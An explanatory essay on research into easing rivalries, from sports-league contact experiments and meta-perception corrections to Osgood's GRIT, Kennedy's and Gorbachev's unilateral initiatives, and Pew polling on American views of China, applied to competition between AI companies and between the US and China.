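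*Building Social Cohesion Between Christians and Muslims Through Soccer in Post-ISIS Iraq* (Mousa, 2020) describes an experiment in northern Iraq, where Islamic State had driven Christians from their homes. Mousa organised two-month leagues for 51 amateur football teams and randomly assigned Christian players to an all-Christian team or to one that included a few Muslims. Compared with players on all-Christian teams, those with Muslim teammates were 13 percentage points more likely to sign up for a mixed team the next season and 26 points more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to win a sportsmanship award. Six months after the league, they were 49 points more likely to be training with Muslims.

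Players from the mixed teams came to trust Muslims in the league but did not extend that trust to Muslim strangers. They were not clearly more likely to use a restaurant voucher in Mosul, a mostly Muslim city, or to attend a mixed social event, and their opinions of Muslims in general did not improve consistently.

Joint safety work could have the same effect on an Anthropic engineer, who might come to trust the few people she works with at OpenAI while still thinking the company reckless. This would fall far short of reversing hostile framing, but it could help in an emergency if she needed to call one of them.

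### Correcting what people think the other side thinks

Contact takes months to organise, but telling people that they are wrong about what the other group thinks of them is much quicker. Psychologists call such beliefs meta-perceptions. Lees and Cikara studied them in seven experiments and a survey, with 4,282 participants in all (*Inaccurate Group Meta-Perceptions Drive Negative Out-Group Attributions in Competitive Contexts*, 2020). They asked Democrats and Republicans, for example, how the opposing party would feel about something their own party had done. People consistently expected a more negative reaction than members of the opposing party reported.

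They made this mistake when the groups were competing but not when they were cooperating. The most mistaken people were more likely to think the other party was obstructing them on purpose. After Lees and Cikara showed participants the real answers, the participants attributed less hostile motives to the other side, and those who had been most wrong changed the most.

Ruggeri and colleagues repeated two of these experiments with 10,207 people in 26 countries for *The General Fault in Our Fault Lines* (2021). Using divisions that mattered locally, they found similar mistakes and a similar benefit from correcting them. This makes the result one of the better established in the field, although both teams looked mainly at what people believed straight after the correction. There is some evidence that the effects can last longer. In 2022 Mernyk and colleagues told Americans that the opposing party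 supported political violence far less than they had assumed. The participants' own support for violence fell, and the researchers could still detect the difference about a month later.

Researchers could test this kind of correction at AI companies fairly cheaply. Suppose OpenAI's employees guess that 80% of Anthropic's staff think OpenAI is careless about safety, and a confidential survey puts the figure at 50%. Publishing the survey would probably reduce hostility. If the real figure were 90%, publishing it would increase hostility. A truthful correction can help only when the other side's opinion is kinder than people expect, which is less likely when the other side works at a company that recruits people by saying it is safer than its competitors.

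### Twenty-five treatments at once

Methods are hard to compare when each team tests its own on different people, so Voelkel and colleagues ran a megastudy, a single large experiment that compares many treatments. They invited academics and practitioners to propose short online treatments for hostility between American Democrats and Republicans, received 252 proposals and tested 25 of them on 32,059 people. They published the results in 2024 as *Megastudy Testing 25 Treatments to Reduce Antidemocratic Attitudes and Partisan Animosity*.

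Of the 25 treatments, 23 made people less hostile to the opposing party, the best by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. The strongest treatments showed likeable people with different political beliefs or emphasised an identity that both parties shared. One was a beer advertisement in which strangers build a bar together before discovering that they disagree about politics. Two weeks later the effects were much smaller, but some were still measurable.

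How fast such effects fade matters a great deal in a rivalry that lasts years. If a 10-point improvement halved every two weeks, for instance, less than one point would remain after seven weeks. A single video might help two leaders get through a difficult meeting, but it could hardly sustain an agreement between their organisations.

Voelkel and colleagues reduced support for undemocratic practices most by correcting people's misperceptions of the other party or warning them that democracy could collapse. The treatments that made people like the other party more were less effective at reducing that support. By analogy, the heads of two AI companies might not need to like each other to cooperate on safety, and a vivid account of what could go wrong for both might help more than a friendly dinner.

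In *Paradoxical Thinking as a New Avenue of Intervention to Promote Peace* (2014), Hameiri and colleagues used short videos that took familiar beliefs about a conflict to an extreme, whereas most attempts at persuasion tell people that their view of an opponent is too harsh. One video message, for example, was that Israel needed the conflict with the Palestinians to stay united. The researchers showed the videos repeatedly to some of the roughly 160 Israeli Jews in the study, over several weeks around the Israeli election of 2013. People who saw them became more conciliatory, especially those in the political centre and on the right, and reported voting more for parties that favoured a peaceful settlement. They remained more conciliatory a year later.

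That effect lasted longer than any other described here. The likely reason is that people could not easily dismiss an argument that seemed to be on their side, and had to decide for themselves how much of it they believed. But the sample was small, and the researchers relied on what people said about their votes. A similar message about AI could be that Americans should thank China for sparing their companies the trouble of regulation. Some officials would see that this is absurd, but others might agree with it.

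### Looking at a rivalry through the other side's eyes

Asking people to imagine a rival's point of view seems well suited to easing a security dilemma, because each side might then see how alarming its own precautions look. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) tested this approach in *Perspective Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking*, using parallel survey experiments in the United States and China. They found signs of security dilemma thinking in both publics, and Kertzer writes in a summary that these were especially pronounced among Chinese respondents.

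Perspective-taking shifted people's policy preferences, but often towards escalation. It could backfire when people felt the rival threatened their identity or goals.

This makes sense because imagining a rival's thoughts supplies no new information about the rival, so people rely on what they already believe. Suppose an American official believes that China wants to dominate Asia. When she imagines how Beijing sees a sale of American chips, she pictures officials working out how to exploit it, and she becomes more worried. A colleague who thinks China is mainly frightened would imagine fear instead, and might become more cautious about provoking China.

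In *Perceiving a Competitor*, a monograph for the US Army War College, Abbe (2026) describes a "perspective paradox" in which people most need an accurate view of a rival when the stakes are high, but competition makes their biases worse. She recommends "perspective seeking", or looking for evidence that could disprove one's assumptions. That requires people who know the other country, and she notes that few Americans speak a Chinese language and that travel between the US and China has fallen since 2020.

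Telling people why a rival might not be dangerous has not worked well either. Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable Is the Security Dilemma?*, ran parallel experiments in the United States and China in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted people to consider four things that scholars expect to make a security dilemma milder:

- whether one can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones
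- how much the two economies depend on each other
- the existence of nuclear weapons
- the fact that each side's fear feeds the other's

None of these easily reduced how threatening people thought the other country was.

Other experiments have had more encouraging results. *Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes* describes three waves of a survey experiment in which 6,292 respondents considered an agreement with China or India on climate change or nuclear proliferation. Inviting people to "step into" the other country's perspective modestly raised support for cooperation, but the whole effect came from people with weak attachments to a political party. The researchers say on the Journal of Politics blog that many respondents barely changed their minds, while independents and moderate Republicans shifted quite a lot.

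The subject of the exercise may explain much of the difference. A treaty on climate change or nuclear weapons deals with a problem that worries both countries, so imagining the other side's view may reveal a shared interest. In a military rivalry, it can reveal the other side's plan to win. AI could fall into either category, depending on whether an American is thinking about China losing control of an AI system, which is a danger to both countries, or about Chinese drone swarms.

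The evidence on perspective-taking is also disputed. *Patriotism or Pressure (2025)*, which uses existing survey and experimental data from both countries, reports that perspective-taking made people less inclined to escalate. This preprint has not been peer reviewed, so it is weaker evidence than the published study, but it suggests the result may depend partly on how researchers analyse the data.

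People may respond better to information about ordinary lives than to an exercise in strategy. In *Interpersonal Expression of Anti-Foreign Sentiment*, Li and Shi surveyed Americans and Chinese at the same time. Both groups viewed the other country more favourably when the survey led them to think about its people rather than an abstract country. This resembles the megastudy's finding about likeable individuals, but it is little evidence of whether someone who warms to Chinese people would also relax an export control.

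In national survey experiments in China, Samuel Chan and Kai Quek tested the arguments that the government uses to contain anti-foreign sentiment. The arguments made citizens more willing to cooperate with a foreign rival, though they did not always change how people felt about it. Highly patriotic citizens were harder to persuade, unless the government's attempt to persuade them was obvious. A government that had spent years encouraging hostility might therefore be able to restrain it, at least enough to allow cooperation.

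### Three messages about an AI arms race

*Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reports the closest test of how messages about AI itself affect people. In June 2018, the study surveyed 2,000 American adults through the polling firm YouGov. Every participant read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. About a quarter read nothing more, and the rest read one of three additional messages.

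The nationalist message argued for investing heavily to stay ahead of China, and quoted a leaked memo accusing China of running a "21st Century Manhattan Project". The war message warned that both countries might rush to deploy weapons they could not control, and quoted Elon Musk's view that competition over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war. The common humanity message gave the same warning about weapons, but ended with the physicist Stephen Hawking's view that AI could be disastrous but that researchers could also use it for the good of the world.

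Participants then responded to two proposals. One was to invest more in military AI even if this worsened the arms race. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China even if the United States had to give up some advantages.

| Message | Agreed with more military AI | Disagreed with more military AI | Agreed with cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 13.8% | 48.5% |
| Nationalist | 47.8% | 17.0% | 45.9% |
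| War | 46.1% | 19.8% | 50.3% |
| Common humanity | 49.7% | 12.9% | 51.2% |

Only the war message had a statistically clear effect, and only on military investment. The share of people who agreed fell by only about 3 percentage points. Zhang and Dafoe's chapter *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports this as a 27% reduction in agreement, which is easy to misread as 27 percentage points.

The 27% seems to be the fall in the average score, where strong agreement counted as 2, a neutral answer as 0 and strong disagreement as −2. If everyone who answered "don't know" is given the overall average, the score falls from about 0.61 to 0.45, which is 27% when calculated from the unrounded scores. This percentage depends on where zero is on the scale. On a scale from 1 to 5, the same answers would average 3.61 and 3.45, a fall of less than 5%. The change is about 0.15 standard deviations, less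 than half the average effect of contact.

Even this small effect may not be reliable. The common humanity message contained the same warning about uncontrolled weapons but did not change support for military spending. Perhaps Hawking's optimism cancelled out the warning, or people found Musk's talk of a world war more frightening. The effect could also be due to chance, because Zhang and Dafoe compared three messages on two questions. If none of the messages had worked and the six comparisons were independent, there would still have been about a one in four chance that at least one would pass the usual significance test.

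Many participants saw no conflict between arming and cooperating. Their answers to the questions about military investment and cooperation were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), and 29% of those who wanted cooperation also wanted more military investment. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that warnings about an arms race need to explain the trade-off, since an American who wants both policies may not realise that China could see US military investment as a reason to refuse cooperation.

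The experiment cannot show whether the race narrative makes people hostile, because all the participants read that an arms race was beginning, even those who received no further message. Zhang and Dafoe also asked about policies but not about China's intentions, and measured opinions only once. Nobody seems to have published a direct repeat since, although in 2018 most Americans had never used a chatbot like ChatGPT, and their opinions may be firmer now. A new version should include people who read about Chinese AI without any mention of a race, and should question everyone again a month later.

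### People who are paid to compete

Most of these experiments tested members of the public, boys or amateur footballers. Executives and officials might respond differently because they know more about the rivalry, but expertise may matter less than one would think. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of treatments that researchers had tried on both political elites and the public, and found that political scientists overstate how differently the two groups make decisions. Many gaps between their opinions come from basic differences such as demographic make-up, not from elites' specialist knowledge.

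A stronger reason for caution is that executives face consequences for acting on a new belief. Suppose the head of an AI company is 80% sure that her rival would break an agreement to pause. If she pauses and the rival cheats, her company loses $10 billion. If both pause, her company gains the equivalent of $5 billion in safety. After a joint project, she lowers her estimate to 60%, which would be an excellent result for an experiment. She would still expect to lose $4 billion by pausing, so she refuses. She should agree only if she puts the chance of cheating below one in three.

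Someone could report less hostility toward a rival in a survey without treating the rival any differently. She might change her conduct if an agreement with the rival included inspections or penalties, which would reduce both the chance of cheating and the damage it could do. Her improved opinion and the new rules would then each make the other more useful.

Executives also decide in groups, and groups tend to compete harder than individuals. Wildschut and colleagues reviewed 130 comparisons of groups and individuals in 2003, mostly from games like the prisoner's dilemma, and found that groups were more competitive by about 0.77 standard deviations. A manager who feels generous towards a rival may still hesitate to make a concession that would cost her colleagues their bonuses.

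Groups don't reliably correct their members' mistakes either. In three large experiments, Kertzer and colleagues studied biases that make foreign policy more hawkish, including reactive devaluation. Groups were just as biased as individuals, whether or not they had a leader, and diverse groups did no better than uniform ones. In a later experiment, groups began with a higher estimate of an adversary's determination than individuals did and changed it less after receiving new information. If a board holds on to its first impression of a rival in the same way, persuading its members one at a time may not be enough.

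Jost, Kertzer and colleagues studied 2,685 discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. Presidents were more likely to choose conflict when hawkish advisers dominated the discussion, even after the researchers accounted for the president's own views. This was not an experiment, so the same circumstances may have led hawkish advisers to dominate and presidents to choose conflict. Still, the finding suggests that an AI company could make less hostile decisions by changing who attends its meetings, even if nobody changes their mind about a rival.

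Giving people more time could also help. In four studies, including an experiment with time pressure, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer found that people who follow their intuition tend to favour retaliation and threats, while those who think carefully tend to favour diplomacy. Abbe likewise advises military leaders to slow their decisions so they have a chance to catch errors. OpenAI left itself very little time for this when it rushed to release ChatGPT after a rumour about Anthropic.

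## Can one side start a reversal by moving first?

When relations between countries improved after the Second World War, the competition usually eased before public opinion of the rival improved. The psychologist Charles Osgood believed that a government did not have to wait for the competition to ease. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), he told a disarmament group that every move in the Cold War drew a matching military reply and made each side look worse to the other. He found this encouraging because governments that copied each other's threats might also copy a friendly move. *Unilateral Initiatives* quotes a similar argument, that both sides had built the arms race one unilateral step at a time, without negotiating it.

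### An arms race in reverse

Osgood set out his method in a 1962 book, *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, and called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. A government first announces a policy of reducing tension. It then names a small concession in advance, invites the rival to reciprocate, and carries out the concession whatever the rival replies. If the rival reciprocates, the next concession can be larger. If the rival does nothing, the government keeps making small concessions for a considerable time, so that its change in policy becomes hard to deny. Throughout, it keeps the weapons it needs to defend itself.

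Bunn (2023) argues in *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers* that if the rival does something warlike, the government that moved first should respond firmly enough to show that it is not weak, but not so harshly that it ends the process. It should also not ask for anything specific in return for its first move, because a tense rival will probably find any specific demand excessive. Letting the rival choose its response also avoids some reactive devaluation, since the rival never has to accept a plan its enemy wrote.

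Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes other rules from the book, which require the government to vary its concessions across subjects and regions and to keep the rival from predicting the next one. Osgood suggested modest steps, such as the United States closing some foreign bases, or making its early warning system work in both directions so that Moscow could see that no American attack was coming. He complained that Washington spent far less on thinking up such initiatives than on paying experts to predict their failure.

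Psychologists tested parts of the method in games like the prisoner's dilemma. In 1978 one of them, Svenn Lindskold, reviewed this research and found that it generally supported Osgood. People cooperated more when the other player announced a cooperative move and then made it, and repeated conciliatory moves built trust.

The results on retaliation were less clear. In one experiment, a programmed opponent punished people for penalising it, then began sending honest promises to cooperate. People cooperated more at first if the earlier punishment had matched their own penalty than if it had been a different size. This advantage soon faded, presumably because the opponent never retaliated when people exploited its promises. An opponent that had not retaliated did not do significantly worse than the one that had retaliated equally. The players risked only points, so these games cannot show how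 a government would behave if a mistake could make it lose a war.

### What makes a concession believable

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, used game theory to study when a frightened rival should believe that a friendly act is sincere. Suppose two countries must each decide whether to cooperate or defect, for example by keeping or breaking an arms agreement. A trustworthy country likes mutual cooperation best, while an untrustworthy one would rather defect when the other cooperates. Neither country knows which kind the other is. The payoffs below are illustrative.

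| Country and choice | If the rival cooperates | If the rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy: cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Trustworthy: defect | 2 | 1 |
| Untrustworthy: cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Untrustworthy: defect | 3 | 1 |

An untrustworthy country always does better by defecting. For a trustworthy country, the best choice depends on p, the chance that its rival is also trustworthy and will cooperate. If the country cooperates, it gets 3 from a trustworthy rival and nothing from an untrustworthy one, an average of 3p. If it defects, it gets 2 from a trustworthy rival and 1 from an untrustworthy one, an average of 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Cooperating is better only if 3p exceeds 1 + p, so p must be more than one half.

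Suppose a trustworthy country thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is trustworthy. It will defect. If the rival is just as trustworthy and just as worried, each country gets 1 when it could have had 3.

A concession can change this. If only a trustworthy rival would make it, a country that sees it can be certain the rival is trustworthy. More realistically, suppose that 80% of trustworthy rivals would make the concession and 10% of untrustworthy ones would. By Bayes' rule, a country that sees the concession should raise its estimate of the chance that the rival is trustworthy from 30% to 77%, and cooperating becomes the better choice. But if the concession gives up so little that 80% of both kinds would make it, the estimate stays at 30%.

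A concession is convincing only if an untrustworthy rival would lose more by making it than a trustworthy one would. Winning the country's cooperation raises either rival's payoff from 1 to 3, though the untrustworthy one gets there by cheating. Each would give up as much as 2 to be believed, so if both would lose the same amount, however large, either both will make the concession or neither will. Scrapping tanks that stand ready for a surprise attack might take 1 from a peaceful country and 2.5 from an aggressor. The peaceful country would still gain, ending with 2 instead of 1, but the aggressor would end with 0.5, so it keeps its tanks. Kydd's general result is that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

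Distrust can still prevent the concession, because a peaceful country benefits from giving up its tanks only if its rival is trustworthy and responds. With these numbers, it would have to be more than two-thirds sure of that before acting. Two peaceful countries could therefore each wait indefinitely for the other to go first.

Osgood's small steps make a reversal easier to start, but they are also easier to fake. In the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), Bunn says the first step should be small and reversible enough to be safe, yet large and indisputable enough to prove that something has changed. Few steps meet both conditions, because a government that can safely undo a friendly act could also be planning to undo it.

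Persistence partly solves this problem. If each small step is only 1.3 times as likely to come from a trustworthy rival as from an untrustworthy one, four steps would raise the estimated chance that the rival is trustworthy from 30% to about 55%, provided that each is independent evidence. Yoder and Spaniel (2022) argue in *Costly Concealment* that a government can reassure others just by consistently describing its policy as cooperative, because a hostile government that did the same would have to hide what it was really doing, which is costly.

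People do respond to such signals, although not always as the model implies. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in the laboratory and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts. But *Price of Peace* (2020) describes two survey experiments with Americans on the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, in which costly signals mainly persuaded the people who needed reassurance least, so opinions moved further apart. A government may therefore make a major concession and win over only those in the rival country who already half trusted it.

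### Kennedy's speech and what followed

On 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy told graduates at American University that both sides in the Cold War had to change. He also promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not (Kennedy 1963, *American University Commencement*).

The Soviet Union stopped jamming Western radio so that its citizens could hear the speech, and printed the full text in its main newspapers. Within five days, according to Clinton St. Quarterly, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. Within ten days, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. A treaty banning all but underground nuclear tests was ready in about six weeks. Over the following months, each side announced cuts in military spending and in the production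 of nuclear weapons material, and modest troop withdrawals in Central Europe. They neither negotiated these cuts in detail nor verified them. Khrushchev called this "a policy of reciprocal example".

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated the episode as a real-world trial of such initiatives in *The Kennedy Experiment*. He found that the thaw began to stall by autumn, partly because its success had led the Soviet Union to offer initiatives of its own, which the United States had to match to sustain the thaw. American officials also thought public hopes were running too high, West Germany objected, and an election year was coming. Bunn thinks Etzioni overlooked further initiatives under President Johnson, so the process may have slowed rather than stopped.

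Kennedy probably wasn't following Osgood's plan. Bunn writes that Kennedy knew the book, and Sarah Bidgood, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, found it listed in his papers. But one of the entries records a copy that a man in Ann Arbor had sent in, which does not show that Kennedy read it. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said in the 1980s that he had only recently heard of GRIT and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech.

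Kennedy also took less of a risk than the story suggests. The JFK Library notes that he used the speech to announce test-ban talks that Khrushchev and the British prime minister had already agreed to. Kriesberg (1984), in *Social theory and the de-escalation of international conflict*, adds that Khrushchev had privately indicated that he wanted an agreement and an opening gesture. Khrushchev was also quarrelling with China and could use a test ban to put pressure on Beijing. The United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests the previous November, so it gave up fairly little by pausing. By Kydd's reasoning, Moscow should have learned little from the pause alone. Kennedy's suggestion that America might share responsibility for the Cold War was probably harder to fake, because his opponents at home could use it against him.

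Kriesberg compared several attempts to ease the US-Soviet and Israeli-Egyptian conflicts. Sorting his examples by whether one side made a major public gesture gives a rough idea of how much such gestures mattered.

| | Agreement followed | No agreement followed |
|---|---|---|
| Major public gesture | Kennedy's speech, 1963; Egyptian president Anwar Sadat's visit to Jerusalem, 1977 | Soviet troop reductions in East Germany, 1979 |
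| No comparable gesture | Austrian State Treaty, 1955; US–Soviet arms agreements, 1972 | Polish plan for a nuclear-free Central Europe; American proposal for missile talks, 1967; Sadat's peace offer, 1971 |

Sadat's two attempts at peace with Israel are a useful comparison. In 1971 he offered a partial settlement, which failed. Six years later he flew to Jerusalem, an irrevocable step televised around the world, and a peace treaty followed in 1979. But other conditions had changed too, since there had been another war and Israel had a different government. Kriesberg concludes that a gesture works only if many other conditions are favourable, and that between these rivals failed attempts are easier to find than successful ones. Rivals often dismiss an initiative as a trick.

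### Gorbachev's unmatched moratorium and deeper cuts

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader in March 1985, had to persist much longer without reciprocation. That August he stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration continued testing and called the moratorium propaganda, pointing out that the Soviet Union had just completed a series of tests. Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times before resuming tests in February 1987.

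Gorbachev's later concessions would have been harder for an aggressor to make. In the December 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States and to let American inspectors visit its bases. A year later, Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 men and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, along with units trained for assaults across rivers. A country that only wanted to defend itself could do without those units more easily than one planning to invade West Germany. Kydd applied his model to Gorbachev's efforts at reassurance.

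American opinion of the Soviet Union improved quickly in the late 1980s. Only 5% of Americans had a favourable view of the country in 1954. Gallup recorded a rise from 25% in 1987 to 62% in 1989, while unfavourable opinion fell from 71% to 29%. Part of that jump may come from a change in the question, since Gallup dates its current format to 1989. But the Los Angeles Times' *The Times Poll: Americans Look More Favorably on Soviets* reported a similar trend in the share who called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", which fell from 55% in the mid-1980s to 49% in November 1985 and 32% by late 1987.

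Many people had therefore softened their views before the troop cuts, which were the more convincing signal. Summits, Gorbachev's manner and his reforms at home probably all contributed. Domestic reform may have been easier to begin than disarmament, because much of what a government gains or loses from reform does not depend on how its rival responds.

Americans' warmer opinions of the Soviet Union were also shallower than they looked. A joint American and Soviet poll, described in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Poll Finds Positive Feelings* in December 1987, found that 63% of Americans felt friendly towards the Soviet people but 75% had negative feelings towards the Kremlin. The Christian Science Monitor's *In US, a New View of the East in '89* criticised polls in which 60 to 70% viewed Gorbachev favourably. When pollsters also offered "undecided" and "haven't heard enough" as answers,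 only 47% viewed him favourably, though just 7% viewed him unfavourably. After Chinese troops killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989, Americans seem to have held it against Moscow as well. The Los Angeles Times' *The Times Poll: Americans' High Regard for China Abruptly Sours* found them about evenly divided over the Soviet Union, which most had viewed favourably three months earlier.

Even so, much of the improvement lasted. The *1990 Chicago Council Survey* (Chicago Council on Global Affairs, 1991) found that by 1990 Americans no longer regarded the Soviet Union as their main adversary. *American Public Opinion About Russia* (Carroll, 2005) reports favourable ratings of 66% in August 1991, 49% in 1995 and 61% in 2005. But in 2023, a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Gallup found that 90% of Americans viewed Russia unfavourably.

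It would be unfair to blame Gorbachev's method for this collapse, because the Soviet Union no longer existed and Americans were reacting to a war that a different government had started. Even when concessions change how people see a rival, they cannot bind its later leaders.

### Was it trust, pressure or weakness?

The most obvious danger is that a rival will accept concessions and offer nothing back. The United States did roughly that during Gorbachev's test moratorium, and Soviet weapons designers lost 18 months of tests. Osgood's answer was to keep early concessions small, and Bidgood notes that his 1980 version of the method put much more emphasis on protecting a country whose rival defects. This limits the damage at the start, but Bidgood also cites the scholar Nicholas Wheeler's objection that nothing in GRIT ensures that a rival who behaves well over small matters will still do so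 when the stakes are higher and there is more to gain by cheating. Inspections, which the 1987 treaty included, can help with that.

A second objection is that Gorbachev made concessions because he had to. Some argue that Reagan's military build-up forced him to negotiate, but American pressure was already intense in 1983, when Gorbachev's predecessors responded by walking out of the missile talks. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth put more weight on economic decline, which made the Soviet Union's military competition with the West and its hold on Eastern Europe too expensive. Economic decline explains why any Soviet leader would have wanted to save money, but it doesn't explain as well why Gorbachev accepted foreign inspectors, since that didn't save any.

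Weakness also makes a concession harder to interpret. A government that has run out of money will cut its army even if it is still hostile, so the cut is weaker evidence of its intentions. In 1956, John Foster Dulles attributed Soviet troop cuts to economic need, which was a reasonable inference. Concessions that a government could not reverse after its economy recovered are stronger evidence. Moscow could call up soldiers again in a few months, but it could not easily replace destroyed missiles or, after 1989, regain its allies.

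Strong countries can also move first. In 1991, as the Soviet Union was falling apart, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from overseas and destroy most of them. He also took strategic bombers off alert. Moscow responded with similar cuts, and Bunn calls the result the fastest nuclear reductions ever. Nobody could reasonably have seen this as weakness, though Bush urgently wanted to get Soviet weapons under control before the state guarding them collapsed.

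A leader who moves first may also face a backlash at home. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, and hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991. Both men had other enemies and other failures, so their concessions were only part of the reason. Being a hawk helped Israel's prime minister Menachem Begin when he responded to Sadat, but Kriesberg thinks this matters less when most people already support an accommodation. Clinton St. Quarterly draws a different lesson from 1963, that officials will abandon the process unless a large public movement keeps pressing them.

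### What an AI developer or government could do

A useful step in AI would have to be one that a reckless or aggressive rival would be reluctant to take and that the other side could check. Many friendly-sounding steps fail at least one of these tests. For example, the Biden administration proposed a commitment that a human, not a machine, would always decide whether to use nuclear weapons. This is sensible, but an aggressive government would want control over its own weapons as much as a peaceful one would, and outsiders cannot see how a launch system works. The same administration's pledge not to conduct anti-satellite missile tests that scatter debris is easier to check, because other countries can track the debris. Scores of countries had joined it by June 2023, although Russia and China had not.

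American chip sales to China reveal little about Washington's intentions, because a government that wanted only export revenue would allow them too. Beijing could learn more if Washington gave up something that mainly helps a country trying to dominate, though the two governments might disagree about what that is.

Bunn's suggestions for nuclear weapons may transfer better to AI. He proposed letting Chinese or Russian experts monitor American weapons experiments to confirm that the United States was observing the test ban. A government could similarly let foreign experts watch tests of whether an AI system stays under human control, without sharing the model or its training methods. Such visits would be riskier for a country that was hiding a dangerous project. The visitors might learn something of military use, so the first invitation should probably cover an older model.

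The new incident hotline between Washington and Beijing offers a smaller opening. Like the 1963 hotline, it shows little about either side's intentions, because both want one for emergencies. But a government would be making a concession if it used the hotline to report an embarrassing accident in one of its own laboratories before anyone else found out. If it announced beforehand that it would always report such accidents, and then did so, it would be following Osgood quite closely.

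Anthropic has already taken a step of this kind by letting METR's evaluators publish findings without its approval. A company hiding unsafe practices would risk much more by doing this than a careful one would. OpenAI pledged to match it, which was the sort of reply Osgood hoped for, though the agreements OpenAI signed were narrower.

A company could also delay a powerful model. A reckless developer would lose more by doing this, because a careful one at least gets the safety it wanted in return. But rivals cannot see inside each other's data centres and might suspect that training was continuing in secret. Evaluators who already worked inside both companies could confirm that it had stopped. The first delay could be short, with a fixed end date and an open invitation to the other company to match it, so that the company moving first would lose few customers if its rival refused.

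## Is hostility between America and China over AI easing?

Americans have become less hostile towards China since 2024, and in 2026 the two governments agreed to discuss the dangers of AI. But American officials still describe AI as a race, and the US government tightened its chip controls again three days before the two presidents met in November.

### Enemy, competitor or partner?

Pew Research Center has asked Americans several times since 2012 whether they think of China, on balance, as a partner, a competitor or an enemy of the United States. The question is useful because it lets people acknowledge competition without calling China an enemy. The table combines the overall results from Pew Research Center's *Spring 2026 Global Attitudes Survey* (2026) with party figures from *Americans’ views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years* (Silver and Clancy, 2026). The party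 figures include people who only lean towards a party.

| Survey | Partner | Competitor | Enemy | Enemy (Republicans) | Enemy (Democrats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2012 (phone) | 16% | 66% | 15% | – | – |
| Summer 2020 (phone) | 16% | 57% | 26% | – | – |
| Spring 2021 | 9% | 55% | 34% | 53% | 20% |
| January 2022 | 9% | 54% | 35% | 52% | 22% |
| Spring 2022 | 10% | 62% | 25% | 42% | 12% |
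| Spring 2023 | 6% | 52% | 38% | 53% | 27% |
| Spring 2024 | 6% | 50% | 42% | 59% | 28% |
| Spring 2025 | 9% | 56% | 33% | 45% | 22% |
| January 2026 | 10% | 60% | 28% | 44% | 14% |

From spring 2024 to January 2026, the share of Americans who called China an enemy fell by 14 percentage points, while the share who called it a competitor rose by 10. This shift is consistent with a decline in hostile framing.

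An earlier fall in the share of Americans who call China an enemy did not last. The share dropped from 35% to 25% in about two months in early 2022, but a year later it was 38%. Russia invaded Ukraine between the two 2022 surveys, which may have made China seem less threatening by comparison. The United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon shortly before the 2023 survey. The January 2026 figure is still slightly above the 2022 low.

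Pew has also asked since 2005 whether people have a favourable opinion of China. It advises caution in comparing its phone and online results.

| Method | Americans with a favourable opinion of China |
|---|---|
| Phone | 43% (2005), 52% (2006), 42% (2007), 40% (2008), 49% (2009), 49% (2010), 52% (2011), 41% (2012), 36% (2013), 35% (2014), 38% (2015), 37% (2016), 43% (2017), 38% (2018), 26% (2019), 27% (spring 2020), 22% (summer 2020) |
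| Online | 19% (March 2020), 21% (2021), 16% (2022), 14% (2023), 16% (2024), 21% (2025), 27% (2026) |

Favourable opinion of China has nearly doubled in both US parties since 2023, rising from 10% to 18% among Republicans and from 18% to 34% among Democrats. But 71% of Americans still view China unfavourably. Most of the change came from a fall in the share with a "very unfavourable" opinion, from 44% in 2023 to 29% in 2026. The share with a "somewhat unfavourable" opinion hardly changed.

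Online surveys may make opinion look worse than the older phone surveys would. In spring 2020, Pew found 27% of respondents favourable by phone but only 19% online. If that gap has stayed the same, the 27% found online in 2026 would be about 35% by phone, roughly the same as in 2014.

### Why did opinion soften before the summits?

Pew finished its January survey more than three months before Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, so that year's summits cannot have caused the fall in the share of Americans who call China an enemy. The competition had not clearly eased either. The share had already dropped from 42% to 33% by spring 2025, while Trump was raising tariffs on Chinese goods. By contrast, the competition had changed before Americans warmed to China in the 1980s and to Japan in the 1990s.

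Party politics may explain part of the decline. From 2024 to 2026, the share who call China an enemy fell by almost the same amount in both parties, though Silver and Clancy point out that Democrats account for most of the latest change. Nearly all of the fall among Republicans came by spring 2025, soon after Trump replaced Biden. Republicans may have found China less threatening once they trusted the president dealing with it. In March 2026, 71% of them were confident that Trump could make good decisions about China.

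Democrats' views changed more in the following year. Only 11% of them had that confidence in Trump, and some may have thought better of China because he treated it as an opponent. Neither explanation depends on anything China did. Pew's figures are consistent with both but do not test either.

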